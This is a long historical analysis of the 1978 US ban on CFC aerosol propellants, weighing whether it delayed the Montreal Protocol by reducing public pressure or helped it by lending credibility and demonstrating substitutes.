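# Did the 1978 US aerosol ban help or hinder a global agreement on CFCs?

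## What the 1978 ban did and what followed up to the Montreal Protocol

In March 1978 the United States banned most uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as propellants in spray cans. Scientists had concluded that these stable industrial chemicals would thin the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the first treaty to set binding international limits on CFCs.

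People disagree about whether the American ban hastened or delayed the Montreal Protocol. One view is that the ban dealt with the most visible use of CFCs and so reduced the public concern that might have led to an earlier agreement. The other is that it gave the United States credibility, showed that substitutes worked and gave American producers a reason to want the same rules for their foreign rivals. A similar question now arises for artificial intelligence, where a country or company may have to decide whether to accept limits before its rivals do.

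The order of events doesn't show whether the ban helped or hindered the Protocol, because the Protocol had several causes. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, a 1989 article, says that ozone became a domestic issue in the United States and a few other countries in the 1970s and an international issue in the 1980s. The article lists better science, rising public concern and the availability of acceptable substitutes among the sources of the Protocol. The ban could have calmed the public while encouraging substitutes, with opposite effects on the chances of a treaty.

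### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs are dangerous for the same reason that they are useful: hardly anything in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift slowly up to the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometres above the ground, and there ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes one oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂), and then loses it again to a free oxygen atom:

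Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine is not used up when it destroys ozone, so a little of it can destroy a great deal. When ozone thins high in the stratosphere, more ultraviolet light reaches the air below and makes new ozone there, which replaces some of the loss. The models of the 1970s already allowed for this and still predicted a net loss.

In its 1978 rule, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the ozone layer would eventually shrink by 11 to 16 percent if emissions continued at the 1975 rate. Scientists later revised that estimate. A copy of the rule is in *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)*, a folder of government papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. The main worry was skin cancer, followed by harm to plants and animals and a warmer climate. CFCs can stay in the atmosphere for up to a century, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden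 Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018), and they do the same damage whichever country releases them.

In 1975 about half of the CFCs made in the United States went into spray cans. About half of the rest were used as refrigerants, and most of the remainder were used as solvents or to blow plastic foam. Spray makers liked CFCs because they dissolve other ingredients well, give a fine mist and do not burn. Yet sprays were the easiest use to give up. Hydrocarbons or carbon dioxide could propel many of the same products, and a pump, powder or wipe could often replace the can altogether. A shopper could switch to a deodorant without CFCs the same day, but could not so easily replace the coolant sealed inside a refrigerator. Products without CFCs also typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) reported in 1977.

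Hydrocarbons, a substitute for CFCs, are flammable, and some manufacturers were mixing in methylene chloride to make them less so. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that methylene chloride was a mutagen, but it did not think the possible faults of some substitutes justified keeping CFCs.

### From the first warning to the ban

In June 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, warned in the journal *Nature* that CFCs could deplete stratospheric ozone. By September they were calling for a boycott of CFC sprays, and in November the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission for a ban. These dates come from the timeline in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*, by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues.

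*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) recounts that CFC manufacturers paid for full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and that a trade publication suggested the two chemists were working for the KGB. But the industry was divided. In June 1975 S. C. Johnson, a maker of household products, announced that it would drop CFCs from its sprays, and other companies followed within weeks. Makers of CFC-free products were soon advertising against their competitors. Oregon passed its own ban that June, to take effect in 1977. Consumers and companies had therefore begun to move away from CFC sprays well before the federal government acted. Releases of CFCs from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on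 Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

Federal agencies waited for the National Academy of Sciences, which reported in September 1976 that CFCs do rise into the stratosphere and affect the ozone layer. Its committee also advised a delay of up to two years for further research. The agencies began work on rules almost at once, but they set the first deadlines for late 1978, after those two years had run out. FDA ordered warning labels in April 1977, and the agencies proposed the ban in May. Later that year, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require EPA to report by August 1979 on what further steps might be needed to protect the ozone layer, and to propose controls on anything it could reasonably expect to endanger public health by affecting the stratosphere.

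Some thought the evidence was insufficient. The American Chemical Society objected that no earlier regulation had rested on an "unverified scientific projection", and called this "a very dangerous precedent". The FDA answered that the law did not require it to wait for actual injuries, and that nobody could say when research would settle the remaining questions.

Two other commenters argued that the United States should wait because most countries had not begun to regulate CFCs. FDA's commissioner replied that concern was already widespread abroad and cited two international meetings held in the spring of 1977, but he conceded that governments disagreed about how urgent the threat was. The agencies went ahead knowing that most other countries had not acted.

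### What the rules prohibited

FDA and EPA published their final rules together on 17 March 1978. FDA's rule covered food, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices, which made up about 85 percent of the products that used CFC propellants. EPA's rule covered most of the others under the Toxic Substances Control Act. That law was new, and its powers over aerosols were broad enough that the CPSC, the third agency involved, saw no need for its own rule. The two rules took effect in stages.

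| Date | What became illegal | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 1978 | Making CFCs for use as a propellant in most sprays | EPA |
| 15 December 1978 | Filling or packaging most sprays with a CFC propellant | EPA and FDA |
| 15 April 1979 | Putting such sprays into interstate commerce for the first time | FDA |

Shops could keep selling their existing stock. When the agencies proposed the ban in 1977, they expected it to affect a third to a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol containers Americans bought each year. EPA thought the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, and consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year by buying cheaper products.

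The ban had exceptions for "essential" uses. Anyone who wanted FDA to add one had to show that no technically feasible alternative existed, that the product provided a substantial public benefit otherwise unavailable, and that it either released little CFC or had enough benefit to justify the release. Asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams and an inhaled migraine drug qualified. A cortisone spray for the scalp did not, because its advocate had not explained why a lotion would not work. EPA made its own exceptions for a few pesticides and for certain military, electronic and aviation uses.

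The agencies left far more CFC use unregulated than any of these exceptions allowed. The rules did not cover refrigeration, air conditioning, foam or solvents, and a spray could still contain CFCs as a solvent or active ingredient if something else propelled it. EPA acknowledged that the ban might not be enough to protect the ozone layer and had already begun to study the non-aerosol uses. In October 1978, it was expected to decide in 1979 whether to control them.

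The ban covered only some exports. EPA reasoned that a can sprayed abroad harmed Americans as much as one sprayed at home, so it barred American companies from filling CFC cans for foreign customers. They could still sell bulk CFCs to foreign companies that might fill cans themselves. The agency judged this trade small and left it for later.

EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) credits the ban with cutting CFC use in American aerosols by about 95 percent and the country's total CFC consumption by nearly half, although the earlier shift by consumers and companies away from CFC aerosols must account for some of the drop. Other uses then grew, and by 1985 total American consumption had passed its pre-1974 level and made up 29 percent of the world's.

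### Bans in other countries

Sweden announced a ban before the United States did. It made the decision in December 1977, according to the timeline of Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, or in January 1978, according to Today in Conservation, in either case some weeks before the American rules. The Swedish ban took effect later, however. EPA gave 30 June 1979 as the date Sweden would begin to end the use of CFCs in aerosols, eight months after the first American deadline.

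Canada, Norway and Denmark also adopted bans, but it is less clear when. Today in Conservation places all three soon after Sweden's decision and before the American one. Canada's ban cannot have been in force that early, because in October 1978 EPA described Canada as relying on voluntary cuts while it worked on regulations. Some lists of countries with bans include the Netherlands, but in October 1978 it required only a label. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues also list Taiwan as having a ban and mention restrictions in Japan. In Mexico, aerosol makers voluntarily switched from CFCs to compete with cheaper American sprays that used hydrocarbons. West German and Swiss trade associations promised a 30 percent reduction from 1976 levels by 1979, but most of the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, did not adopt a ban.

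### From 1980 to September 1987

In March 1980 the EC's member governments adopted the *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment*, which sought a significant reduction in CFC use over the next few years, particularly in aerosols. That same year, American producers and users of CFCs formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. In 1981 research stations in Antarctica measured about 20 percent less ozone than before, but nobody published the results at the time. In the mid-1980s the Toronto Group, which included the governments of the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, proposed international controls on CFC aerosols. In March 1985 thirty-four countries agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported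 the seasonal loss of ozone that became known as the ozone hole. President Reagan sent the Vienna Convention to the Senate on 4 September 1985. In September 1986 the Alliance ended its opposition to new rules. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

### What "helped" and "hindered" could mean

Saying that the ban helped or hindered means comparing the 1987 agreement with the one governments would have reached without the ban. That comparison has at least three parts, and the ban may have affected each differently.

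One way to judge the ban is by how early an agreement came. Governments agreed on the Protocol in 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper. If they would have agreed on limits in, say, 1982 without the ban, it delayed agreement by five years; if they would have needed until 1992, it brought agreement forward by five. The Vienna Convention does not count as an agreement here because a country could comply with it without limiting its CFC production.

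Another test of the ban's effect is how strict the agreement was. The signatories promised to cut their production and imports of certain CFCs to 50 percent of 1986 levels by 1998, and to freeze production of halons, a related group of chemicals, in 1992, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). These limits applied to all uses of the chemicals, including refrigerators and foams, which the American ban had not covered. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. New measurements of ozone loss drove much of that tightening, so the 1987 terms are a better test of what the ban did.

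EPA counts the United States and 22 other countries as the Montreal Protocol's original signatories, while Andersen, Sherman and colleagues count 24 nations and the European Commission. The number matters less than the share of the world's CFCs that the members made and used, because cuts by a few countries achieve little if others expand to fill the gap. Almost all the countries with significant production or use signed at the start, and by early 1993 the Protocol's members accounted for over 90 percent of world consumption.

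These outcomes can conflict. The Toronto Group's members could perhaps have signed a treaty among themselves several years before 1987, limited to spray cans. But it would have left most other uses of CFCs alone, and several of the signatories would already have had such a ban at home.

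## The case that the ban delayed a global agreement

The ban could have delayed a global agreement by reducing public pressure to regulate CFCs further. Most Americans knew CFCs as the gas in cans of deodorant or hairspray. Once the cans no longer held CFCs, people had less reason to think about the ozone layer, and the press and politicians lost interest too. Producers could then resist rules on refrigeration, foam and solvents more easily. Without pressure from voters, American officials also had less backing when they tried to push other governments towards a treaty. Several writers support parts of this argument, though most also give other reasons for the delay.

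### The spray can and public attention

The public could not see the ozone layer thinning and needed something more familiar to worry about. In *International Regime Formation*, a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Rowlands argues that people take up an environmental problem most readily when they can link their own actions to harm they might suffer. Aerosols made that link easy, because people who used a spray might be helping to cause their own skin cancer. Rowlands adds that global warming lacked such a link because few people connected driving a car with rising seas. A shopper who switched to a CFC-free spray could stop worrying about the ozone layer, even though the refrigerator at home still held CFCs.

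Public attention seems to have fallen after the ban. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a study of the chemical company DuPont, write that public and media interest "had waned following the elimination of CFCs in aerosols". They think the industry no longer needed a lobby to discourage further rules. The journalist Paul Brodeur wrote in the *New Yorker* in 1986 that public concern "virtually disappeared" at that point because most Americans thought the danger had passed (quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*). The law professor Rabin, who had recently been a fellow at the EPA, wrote in early 1981 in *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* that the ban had "appeared to have met public safety concerns".

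None of these passages cites an opinion poll or a count of news stories, so it is hard to tell how much attention fell, or when. Shoppers and companies had begun to give up CFC sprays well before the ban. If people lost interest as the sprays disappeared, they may have started to before March 1978, and some would have lost interest without any ban.

British shops kept selling CFC sprays through most of the 1980s. In 1988 the environmental group Friends of the Earth organised a boycott of them, which Rowlands thinks helped to change the British government's position. Campaigners could still rouse people over spray cans ten years after the American ban, which suggests that the ban had taken a useful target away from campaigners in the United States. But the sprays had been on sale in Britain for that whole decade without causing much public pressure, which Rowlands attributes partly to the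 weakness of European environmental groups before 1987. Americans might also have lost interest if their sprays had still contained CFCs, unless somebody had kept campaigning about them.

### How a partial measure can satisfy demand for a full one

The public often loses interest in unsolved problems. The economist Anthony Downs described the process in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). A dramatic event alarms people about a problem that experts already knew of, and at first the public is confident that society can fix it. Then people learn what a real solution would cost. Some become discouraged, others get bored or avoid thinking about it, and a newer issue takes its place. Attention then stays low, with occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes created during the alarm often continue.

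Ozone followed much of this pattern. The 1974 warning caused alarm, the ozone hole later revived it, and in between EPA kept studying CFCs because Congress had told it to in 1977. But in Downs's account, attention falls whether or not anyone adopts a partial measure, so the ban might have been a lasting gain from a period of concern that would have ended anyway. Blaming the ban for the decline requires showing that it made people lose interest sooner or more completely.

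The ban could have delayed a global agreement by giving voters a false idea of how much the government had done. Few voters know what share of a pollutant a rule covers, and official figures made the ban sound like most of the solution. When the agencies proposed the ban in 1977, the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced that it would eliminate about 60 percent of American CFC emissions. Sprays accounted for a smaller share of CFC production than of emissions, because a spray releases its CFCs at once while a refrigerator can hold them for years. The remaining emissions were also likely to grow. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation working for EPA, forecast in 1980 that American CFC production would rise by 7 percent a year even without aerosols. At that rate, production would double in just over ten years, which is enough to cancel a cut of one half.

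### The cheapest cut first

A partial measure that deals with the easy part first can also make it harder to win support for the rest. Replacing CFCs in sprays saved money. A Worldwatch Institute paper that Rowlands cites put the saving from cheaper hydrocarbon propellants at $165 million in 1983 alone. For the other uses, studies for EPA between 1978 and 1982 found potential substitutes in only a third of cases. RAND concluded that existing technology could not address some of the most important uses, including car air conditioning and building insulation. Rabin reports that CFC use would have kept growing, though more slowly, even if EPA had required every feasible control.

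The order of the bans might matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose politicians value the benefit of ending CFC sprays at 5 and the cost at 1, while ending all other uses has a benefit of 5 and a cost of 6. A single law covering everything would have benefits of 10 and costs of 7, so it could pass. If they ban sprays first, a second law covering the other uses would cost more than its benefits and fail. A strict cost-benefit analyst would reject the ban on other uses in either case, but legislatures and treaty negotiators often vote on packages.

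The ban may also have left the industry more united, since it ended the rivalry between sprays with and without CFCs. Few companies sold substitutes for CFC refrigerants or solvents, so most producers and users now had a common interest in preventing new rules. Linden (1993), in *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield that protects*, recounts that DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, led the effort to organise the Alliance in 1980. The producers realised that small businesses in every congressional district would have more influence than a few chemical giants. Senator John Chafee remembered "a parade of CFC users" who said that new limits would hurt their refrigeration businesses. Linden thinks this lobbying was partly why congressional support for further limits dried up. His account is hard to reconcile with Maxwell and Briscoe's view that the industry no longer needed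 a lobby, and it suggests that some pressure for new rules had survived the ban.

The United States probably could not have regulated all uses of CFCs together in 1978, though. EPA was still studying the other uses, and nobody had a good replacement for most refrigerants. If the agencies had delayed the spray rule until they could regulate everything, they would have allowed years of extra emissions with no guarantee of a broader law.

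The rest of the world had not used up its cheapest cuts. Aerosols accounted for 73 percent of the EC's sales of the two main CFCs in 1976, compared with 48 percent in the United States. The Pacific Northwest Laboratory, in a report on the Montreal Protocol for the US Department of Energy, noted that other countries might meet the treaty's early limits simply by restricting aerosols, while the United States no longer could. The ban therefore made equal percentage cuts relatively expensive for the United States, but no more expensive for Europe, the main opponent of strong controls.

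### What the industry said

In their known statements, producers mostly made arguments other than the claim that the ban had solved the problem. One might expect them to have made that claim if the ban had made further rules easier to resist.

In 1978 the British Aerosol Manufacturers Association saw "no hazard in waiting for more definite scientific conclusions", and ICI, Europe's largest CFC producer, denied any need for a "panic ban" (both quoted in Rowlands). The association and ICI were trying to prevent a similar ban in Europe, so they had no reason to praise the American one.

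In the United States, the Alliance said in spring 1981 that 260,000 businesses, most of them small, used CFCs and that most applications had no substitute. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), a paper for a United Nations ozone committee that met that October, relied on the science and did not mention the aerosol ban. It noted that new chemical data had lowered the depletion estimate from about 10 percent to about 6 percent within a year, and said that instruments could already detect a change in ozone of 1 to 2 percent over a decade. It argued that governments could therefore wait until the theory was more certain or until somebody measured a real decline.

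Kevin Fay of the Alliance admitted at a 1995 congressional hearing that in 1980 the industry had expected scientists to disprove the theory altogether, the American Institute of Physics reported. In 1986 the Alliance was still saying that the science was too uncertain to justify action, according to *Du Pont*, a case study by Greenpeace, a campaign group critical of the company.

These are only a few statements from an industry that lobbied for years, and several are second-hand, so someone may have told Congress that the ban was enough. But the statements make it unlikely that the industry depended on that argument, since it had others that worked.

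The ban was linked to the industry's case in one indirect way, through DuPont's later account of why it had opposed further rules in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In that account, from September 1986, the company said it had thought any ozone loss would be slow enough to leave time for research, and it also cited "the lack of growth in total world-wide CFC production". The same statement attributed the earlier fall in production to limits on aerosols in the United States and elsewhere, so DuPont did treat an effect of the ban as a reason to wait.

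The industry had also used this point at the time. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, told Linden that DuPont's representatives had argued at meeting after meeting that the CFC market was "mature". When the chemist Ralph Cicerone said in a 1984 lecture that it was growing, a DuPont manager who advised the Alliance called the figures scandalously wrong. Cicerone was right, but some scientists had believed the company and so felt less need for new rules.

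Rowlands thinks government officials drew a similar conclusion. CFC use was falling worldwide, mainly because of the American ban, and this encouraged a belief that the ozone problem "was quickly receding". Scientists were lowering their depletion estimates in the same years, partly because production had fallen, so officials who were reassured by both were partly counting the same decline twice. This is the most plausible way the ban could have weakened the case for further rules, but Rowlands supports it with production figures and does not quote any official who reasoned like this.

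The ban also cannot explain the whole lull in production. The United States made 44 percent of the world's reported CFCs in 1974, and about half of its output went into sprays, so American sprays used roughly a fifth of the world total. If other uses had grown by 7 percent a year, they would have made up for that loss within three or four years. Yet world production stayed below its 1974 peak until after 1983. Smaller cuts in other countries and the recession of 1982 must have helped hold it down.

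### Washington's pressure on other governments

American officials kept pressing for controls after the ban. At a meeting in Oslo in April 1980, EPA's deputy administrator, Blum, announced that the United States would propose to hold its CFC production at the 1979 level, about 551 million pounds a year (Blum 1980, *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*). Blum said that no country could solve the problem alone and called for "rapid, parallel actions" by all producing nations. That October EPA published its plan for a freeze, with larger cuts to follow if foreign producers made them too. The proposal put CFCs back in the news. Rabin remarks that EPA kept working on CFCs after the ban, when students of regulation might have expected it to neglect them.

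The argument for delay is stronger if it accepts that EPA could keep working without much public support. Even so, the agency's plans may have had few defenders outside it. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, let the plans lapse. It might have hesitated if voters had still cared about ozone as much as they did in 1975. The loss of public attention would then have added to the effect of other causes, such as the change of administration and the lower estimates of ozone depletion.

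American restraint might also have made foreign governments complacent. Rabin feared that if the United States made large cuts on its own, foreign producers would think the problem had shrunk enough to ignore "for a while". The benefit would have been small, since EPA calculated that an immediate American cut of 70 percent, with no controls elsewhere, would reduce eventual ozone depletion only from 32 percent to 26 percent. But Rabin was writing in 1980 about cuts beyond the 1978 ban. Rabin said European producers had taken at least some action in response to the ban, and thought that if the United States now did nothing, they might do nothing either.

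### What would have to be true

The ban could have delayed the Montreal Protocol only if it caused much of the decline in public attention. A sharp drop in news coverage in the months after March 1978 would be good evidence that it did. If coverage had been shrinking steadily since 1976, the switch to CFC-free sprays or boredom would better explain the decline.

This argument also requires that the lost attention could have changed American policy. A change short of a complete ban on CFCs might have been enough, such as EPA's production freeze taking effect or the new administration deciding that dropping the plan was too risky.

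Finally, a tougher American policy would have had to change minds in Europe before 1987, which is the most doubtful condition. The EC's governments had to decide unanimously, and Britain and France opposed strong controls. Both wanted to protect their CFC exports, and both suspected that the Americans were using the ozone issue to damage Concorde, their jointly built supersonic airliner. More public concern in the United States would not have removed either objection.

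## The case that the ban helped bring about a global agreement

When American diplomats asked other governments in the 1980s to limit CFCs, they could say that the United States had already given up most of its CFC sprays and that the replacements worked and usually cost less. People who credit the ban with helping the Montreal Protocol think this made other governments more willing to agree.

They add that American producers lost most of their domestic propellant sales because of the ban, and so had a reason to want the same limits on foreign rivals. Falkner (2005) describes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* how leading chemical companies first opposed binding international controls, then supported them, and later raced to sell the substitutes.

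### Credibility with other governments

The ban gave other governments some evidence that the US took its own warnings about CFCs seriously, because officials had expected it to be costly for the aerosol industry. A government that asks others to accept a limit it has not accepted itself may look as if it wants them to bear the cost. Credibility mattered more than usual for CFCs because the danger was still a prediction, and other governments had to judge whether the Americans believed it. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, recalled in his testimony to a Senate committee, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), that thirty years of measurements had shown no meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes.

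Benedick makes a broader argument for acting early. CFCs last so long that the ozone layer would need decades to recover, so governments had to impose controls well before anyone recorded serious damage. Most were unwilling at first, and Benedick (1999), in *Contrasting Approaches*, credits the United States and the United Nations Environment Programme, under its director Mostafa Tolba, with pushing them. The American ban fits this argument because US agencies adopted it on a theory that most other governments thought too uncertain to act on.

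But the leadership Benedick describes in these two pieces is mainly the diplomacy of the mid-1980s, when the State Department sent teams of diplomats and scientists to win over other producing countries. When he discusses credibility, he is referring to his instruction that his delegation never exaggerate the science, so that opponents could not use an exaggeration against them. A country could follow that rule without having banned anything.

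Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat, chaired the conferences in Vienna in 1985 and Montreal in 1987. His paper *Is the Ozone Depletion Regime a Model for an Emerging Regime* (1991) lists the conditions that made the ozone treaties possible, beginning with leadership by the United States, Canada and the Scandinavian countries. Lang called this role "quite legitimate" because some of these countries had already prohibited inessential uses of CFCs in the late 1970s. As an Austrian, he had less reason than an American to praise American policy.

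Lang was saying who was entitled to lead, however, not that anyone followed because of the bans. When he explains why the EC's resistance weakened, he mentions public opinion and environmental groups. He also came from a sympathetic country, Austria, which Benedick counts among the governments prepared to act on incomplete evidence. A British or French official who admitted to being swayed by the American example would be a much better witness.

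The Foreign Service Journal (2010) goes further than Lang by including the aerosol ban in the early American leadership that it considers critical to the Protocol's success. The magazine is for American diplomats, who might be expected to credit American leadership.

The governments that pushed for a treaty were often those that had banned CFC sprays. Benedick's list of governments willing to act under uncertainty includes the United States, Canada, Sweden, Norway and Denmark, all of which had adopted bans before 1987. The bans may have given them standing, or governments that worried more about ozone may have been more likely both to ban sprays and to push for a treaty. New Zealand is also on the list, but according to Rowlands it did not ban CFC sprays until 1988.

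The ban may have earned the United States some credibility, but it did not produce quick results. The American rules had been in force for more than six years when the EC and Japan refused to accept limits on CFCs at Vienna. The ban also gave the United States less standing once it began to seek limits on all uses, which would be new for every country, including the United States. By 1985 American CFC consumption had passed its pre-1974 level, so American negotiators could not present their own country as a model.

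A sceptical European could also have pointed out that the ban had saved money. Although that makes the ban weaker evidence of American conviction, it better demonstrates that other countries could afford to do the same.

### What replaced CFC propellants

Most spray makers that gave up CFCs switched to hydrocarbons such as propane and butane, which, like CFCs, are liquid under pressure. Each time someone presses the button, a little of the liquid turns to gas and restores the pressure, so the spray stays steady until the can is nearly empty. Carbon dioxide mostly remains a gas inside the can, so its pressure falls as the can empties. A pump needs no propellant because the user's finger supplies the pressure.

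The share of American aerosol products that used CFCs as a propellant fell quickly, from half in 1974 to 29 percent by 1977, according to figures that Rowlands takes from *New Scientist*. The world's use of CFCs, which had been growing by about 10 percent a year, fell by about 15 percent between 1974 and 1975. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* attributes this fall to bad publicity and says that all of it occurred in the United States. When the agencies published the final rules in March 1978, *New Scientist* reported that the industry had already converted many of its products.

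The 1978 ban affected nearly $3 billion in sales, but the aerosol industry suffered little. Some had expected far worse. An executive at Kaiser Aluminum & Chemical warned of laws that could "disrupt our economy and indeed our way of life", and the US Commerce Department calculated in 1975 that a ban on CFCs could cost billions of dollars and affect millions of jobs. The outcome did not disprove the department's forecast, because the department had assumed a ban on nearly all uses. It thought that more than 466,000 people could lose work in refrigeration alone, which the 1978 rules left untouched.

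The ban was only partly responsible for the $165 million that cheaper propellants saved the US economy in 1983, because companies that had switched by 1977 would probably have made their share of the saving anyway. Companies also had to spend money converting their plants because hydrocarbons are flammable, and the saving for a single year doesn't show how much they spent.

In October 1984 the consulting firm ICF completed a study for EPA of how American spray makers had abandoned CFCs between 1970 and 1980. The study considered both regulation and other events, and discussed how far its analysis applied to other countries. Rowlands relies on it for the finding that a change in public habits after the first warnings and the recession of 1974–75 had sped up the development of substitutes. He also cites it to support his view that the ban brought economic benefits. The date is suggestive because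 governments were then negotiating what became the Vienna Convention, and the study would have been useful to an American official who wanted other countries to restrict sprays. However, it is stronger evidence that the substitutes worked than that a ban was needed to show this.

American sprays were still releasing large amounts of CFCs in 1977, so many companies had evidently not changed before the ban, although Andersen and colleagues write in their 2018 history of CFC alternatives that almost every one had. The ban made nearly all of the remaining companies change within about a year. This probably strengthened the demonstration that sprays could do without CFCs. While only volunteers had switched, a sceptic could say that the remaining products were the ones that needed CFCs. After 1979 that was difficult to maintain, except for the few products that the agencies had exempted.

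### How far the substitutes spread

If hydrocarbon sprays were cheaper, manufacturers in other countries had a reason to copy them even without a ban of their own. Andersen and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that the replacements did enter other markets, because of both environmental concern and competitive prices.

Their clearest case is Mexico, where competition from cheaper American sprays drove the switch away from CFCs. The ban's rule on exports may have contributed, because almost any American spray sold in Mexico after 1978 would have used something other than CFCs. Mexico later became the first country to sign the Montreal Protocol and the first to ratify it. Having already moved its sprays off CFCs may have made that easier, but one country is weak evidence, and the Protocol also gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply.

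The case is harder to make for Europe, because the EC was the main opponent of strong controls, but the ban did make one European argument look weak. Benedick recalls that governments there claimed that alternatives to CFCs did not exist, cost too much or were impractical. Andersen and colleagues write that the European aerosol industry denied having alternatives while the European sprays on sale in the United States contained no CFCs. Without the American ban, European companies could have kept exporting CFC sprays to the United States, and nobody could have pointed to this contradiction.

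It did not persuade them to change at home, however. The economist Peter Bohm thought other countries "may well follow suit" because the ban had done only modest harm to consumers and workers (Bohm, in *Controlling Refrigerant Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons*). Norway and Canada adopted bans soon afterwards, but Canada had made only about 2.5 percent of the world's CFCs in 1974. Sweden had decided on its ban before the Americans announced theirs. Rowlands concludes that the expected "domino effect" did not take place.

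A company with a working substitute for CFCs might still use it on only one side of the Atlantic. In 1975 S. C. Johnson promised to drop CFCs from its American products but not from its British ones. Sprays that used CFCs made up less than 5 percent of its aerosol business in the United States and 20 percent in Britain. The company knew how to make sprays without CFCs, but Rowlands suspects that it kept CFCs in Britain at least partly because changing would have cost more there, though the British public was also less alarmed.

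Cheaper propellants also benefited the wrong people from a European government's point of view, because the savings went to companies that filled cans and to their customers, while the chemical companies that made CFCs lost sales. In 1975, when British exports in the trade were worth £70 million, Denis Howell, a British environment minister, said that an aerosol ban could cause "a considerable loss to our balance of payments". Proof that hairspray worked with butane did not remove this concern and may have increased it, since foreign customers could now see that they did not need British CFCs.

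Andersen and colleagues are right that price could persuade manufacturers abroad to adopt the substitutes, but price seems to have had the most effect where those manufacturers competed directly with American ones. It did not outweigh the interests of large CFC producers.

### What sprays could prove about refrigerators and foam

The main objection to the substitutes argument is that finding substitutes for CFCs in spray cans did not show that they could be found for other uses. A propellant only has to push the product out once, whereas a refrigerant has to evaporate and condense repeatedly for years, at pressures that suit the machine, without corroding it. A hydrocarbon leak could also start a fire. In 1975 a federal task force reported the industry's view that no suitable alternatives were known for most refrigeration.

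Later work mostly supported the objection, including the studies for EPA that found possible substitutes for only a third of CFC applications. Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, estimated for the RAND Corporation that holding American production at its 1980 level would cost the economy between $275 million and $342 million over the following decade. The upper figure is only about twice what cheaper propellants saved in 1983, but it is the cost of a freeze, with no reduction. In 1987 a panel of experts from five countries convened by EPA thought new chemicals to replace CFCs would cost three to five times as much to produce.

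Benedick concedes in *Contrasting Approaches* that CFCs had no feasible alternatives except in sprays, and that nearly all uses still lacked replacements when governments signed the Protocol. The treaty was meant to force companies to find them. If governments signed without substitutes for refrigerants and solvents, the success of hydrocarbon sprays cannot have been what reassured them about those uses.

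Even so, sprays were a large part of what governments were negotiating about. According to the figures in Bohm, they accounted for about two-thirds of the two main CFCs used in OECD countries in 1974, and an even larger share in the EC. EPA's "third of applications" counts different uses and doesn't measure the tonnage in each. Since the EC could still make large cuts by giving up CFC sprays, the demonstration was most useful to the governments that most opposed controls. Those governments had known about it since 1979, though, so it probably did more to make an agreement feasible than to make them want one.

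The ban may also have encouraged research into substitutes for CFCs in uses where none were ready, by making further rules seem likely. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that Congress and the agencies were right to start with uses that had ready substitutes, because this helped produce more substitutes and made later controls easier. It quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who described a chicken-and-egg problem in which companies would not develop substitutes without regulation, and many people would not accept regulation without the promise of substitutes.

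The chemical companies' actions offer some support for this. In 1976 DuPont identified a possible replacement, HFC-134a, a chemical without chlorine that most car air conditioners eventually used in place of CFCs. DuPont patented a way of making it in 1980. ICI spent £5 million on alternatives during the 1970s and patented some of the technology for HFC-134a. But DuPont identified the chemical two years before the ban, when the company could already see that regulation was possible. The ban's contribution was to make the threat of regulation more believable, and only until that threat receded in the early 1980s.

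Dialogue Earth also casts doubt on how much public pressure mattered. In an American poll taken just after governments signed the Protocol, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern about it. Newspapers in several countries had printed very few stories about ozone from 1977 to 1985. If American leaders could join a treaty with so little public demand, then losing whatever attention the ban used up would have delayed an agreement less than it seems. Coverage was also low by 1977, before the ban, so the ban may not have caused the lack of attention. This reasoning applies better to the United States than to Europe, where Lang thought public opinion had helped to change governments' minds.

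With hindsight, sprays were a better guide to the other uses of CFCs than the objection allows. By 2017 only about 15 percent of the applications that had once used ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to similar fluorinated ones, according to Andersen and colleagues. In the rest, companies had adopted different technologies, contained the chemicals better or done without them. Spray makers had done much the same in the 1970s when they turned to butane and pumps. Some makers of insulating foam even switched to hydrocarbons and carbon dioxide, which had also replaced CFCs in spray cans.

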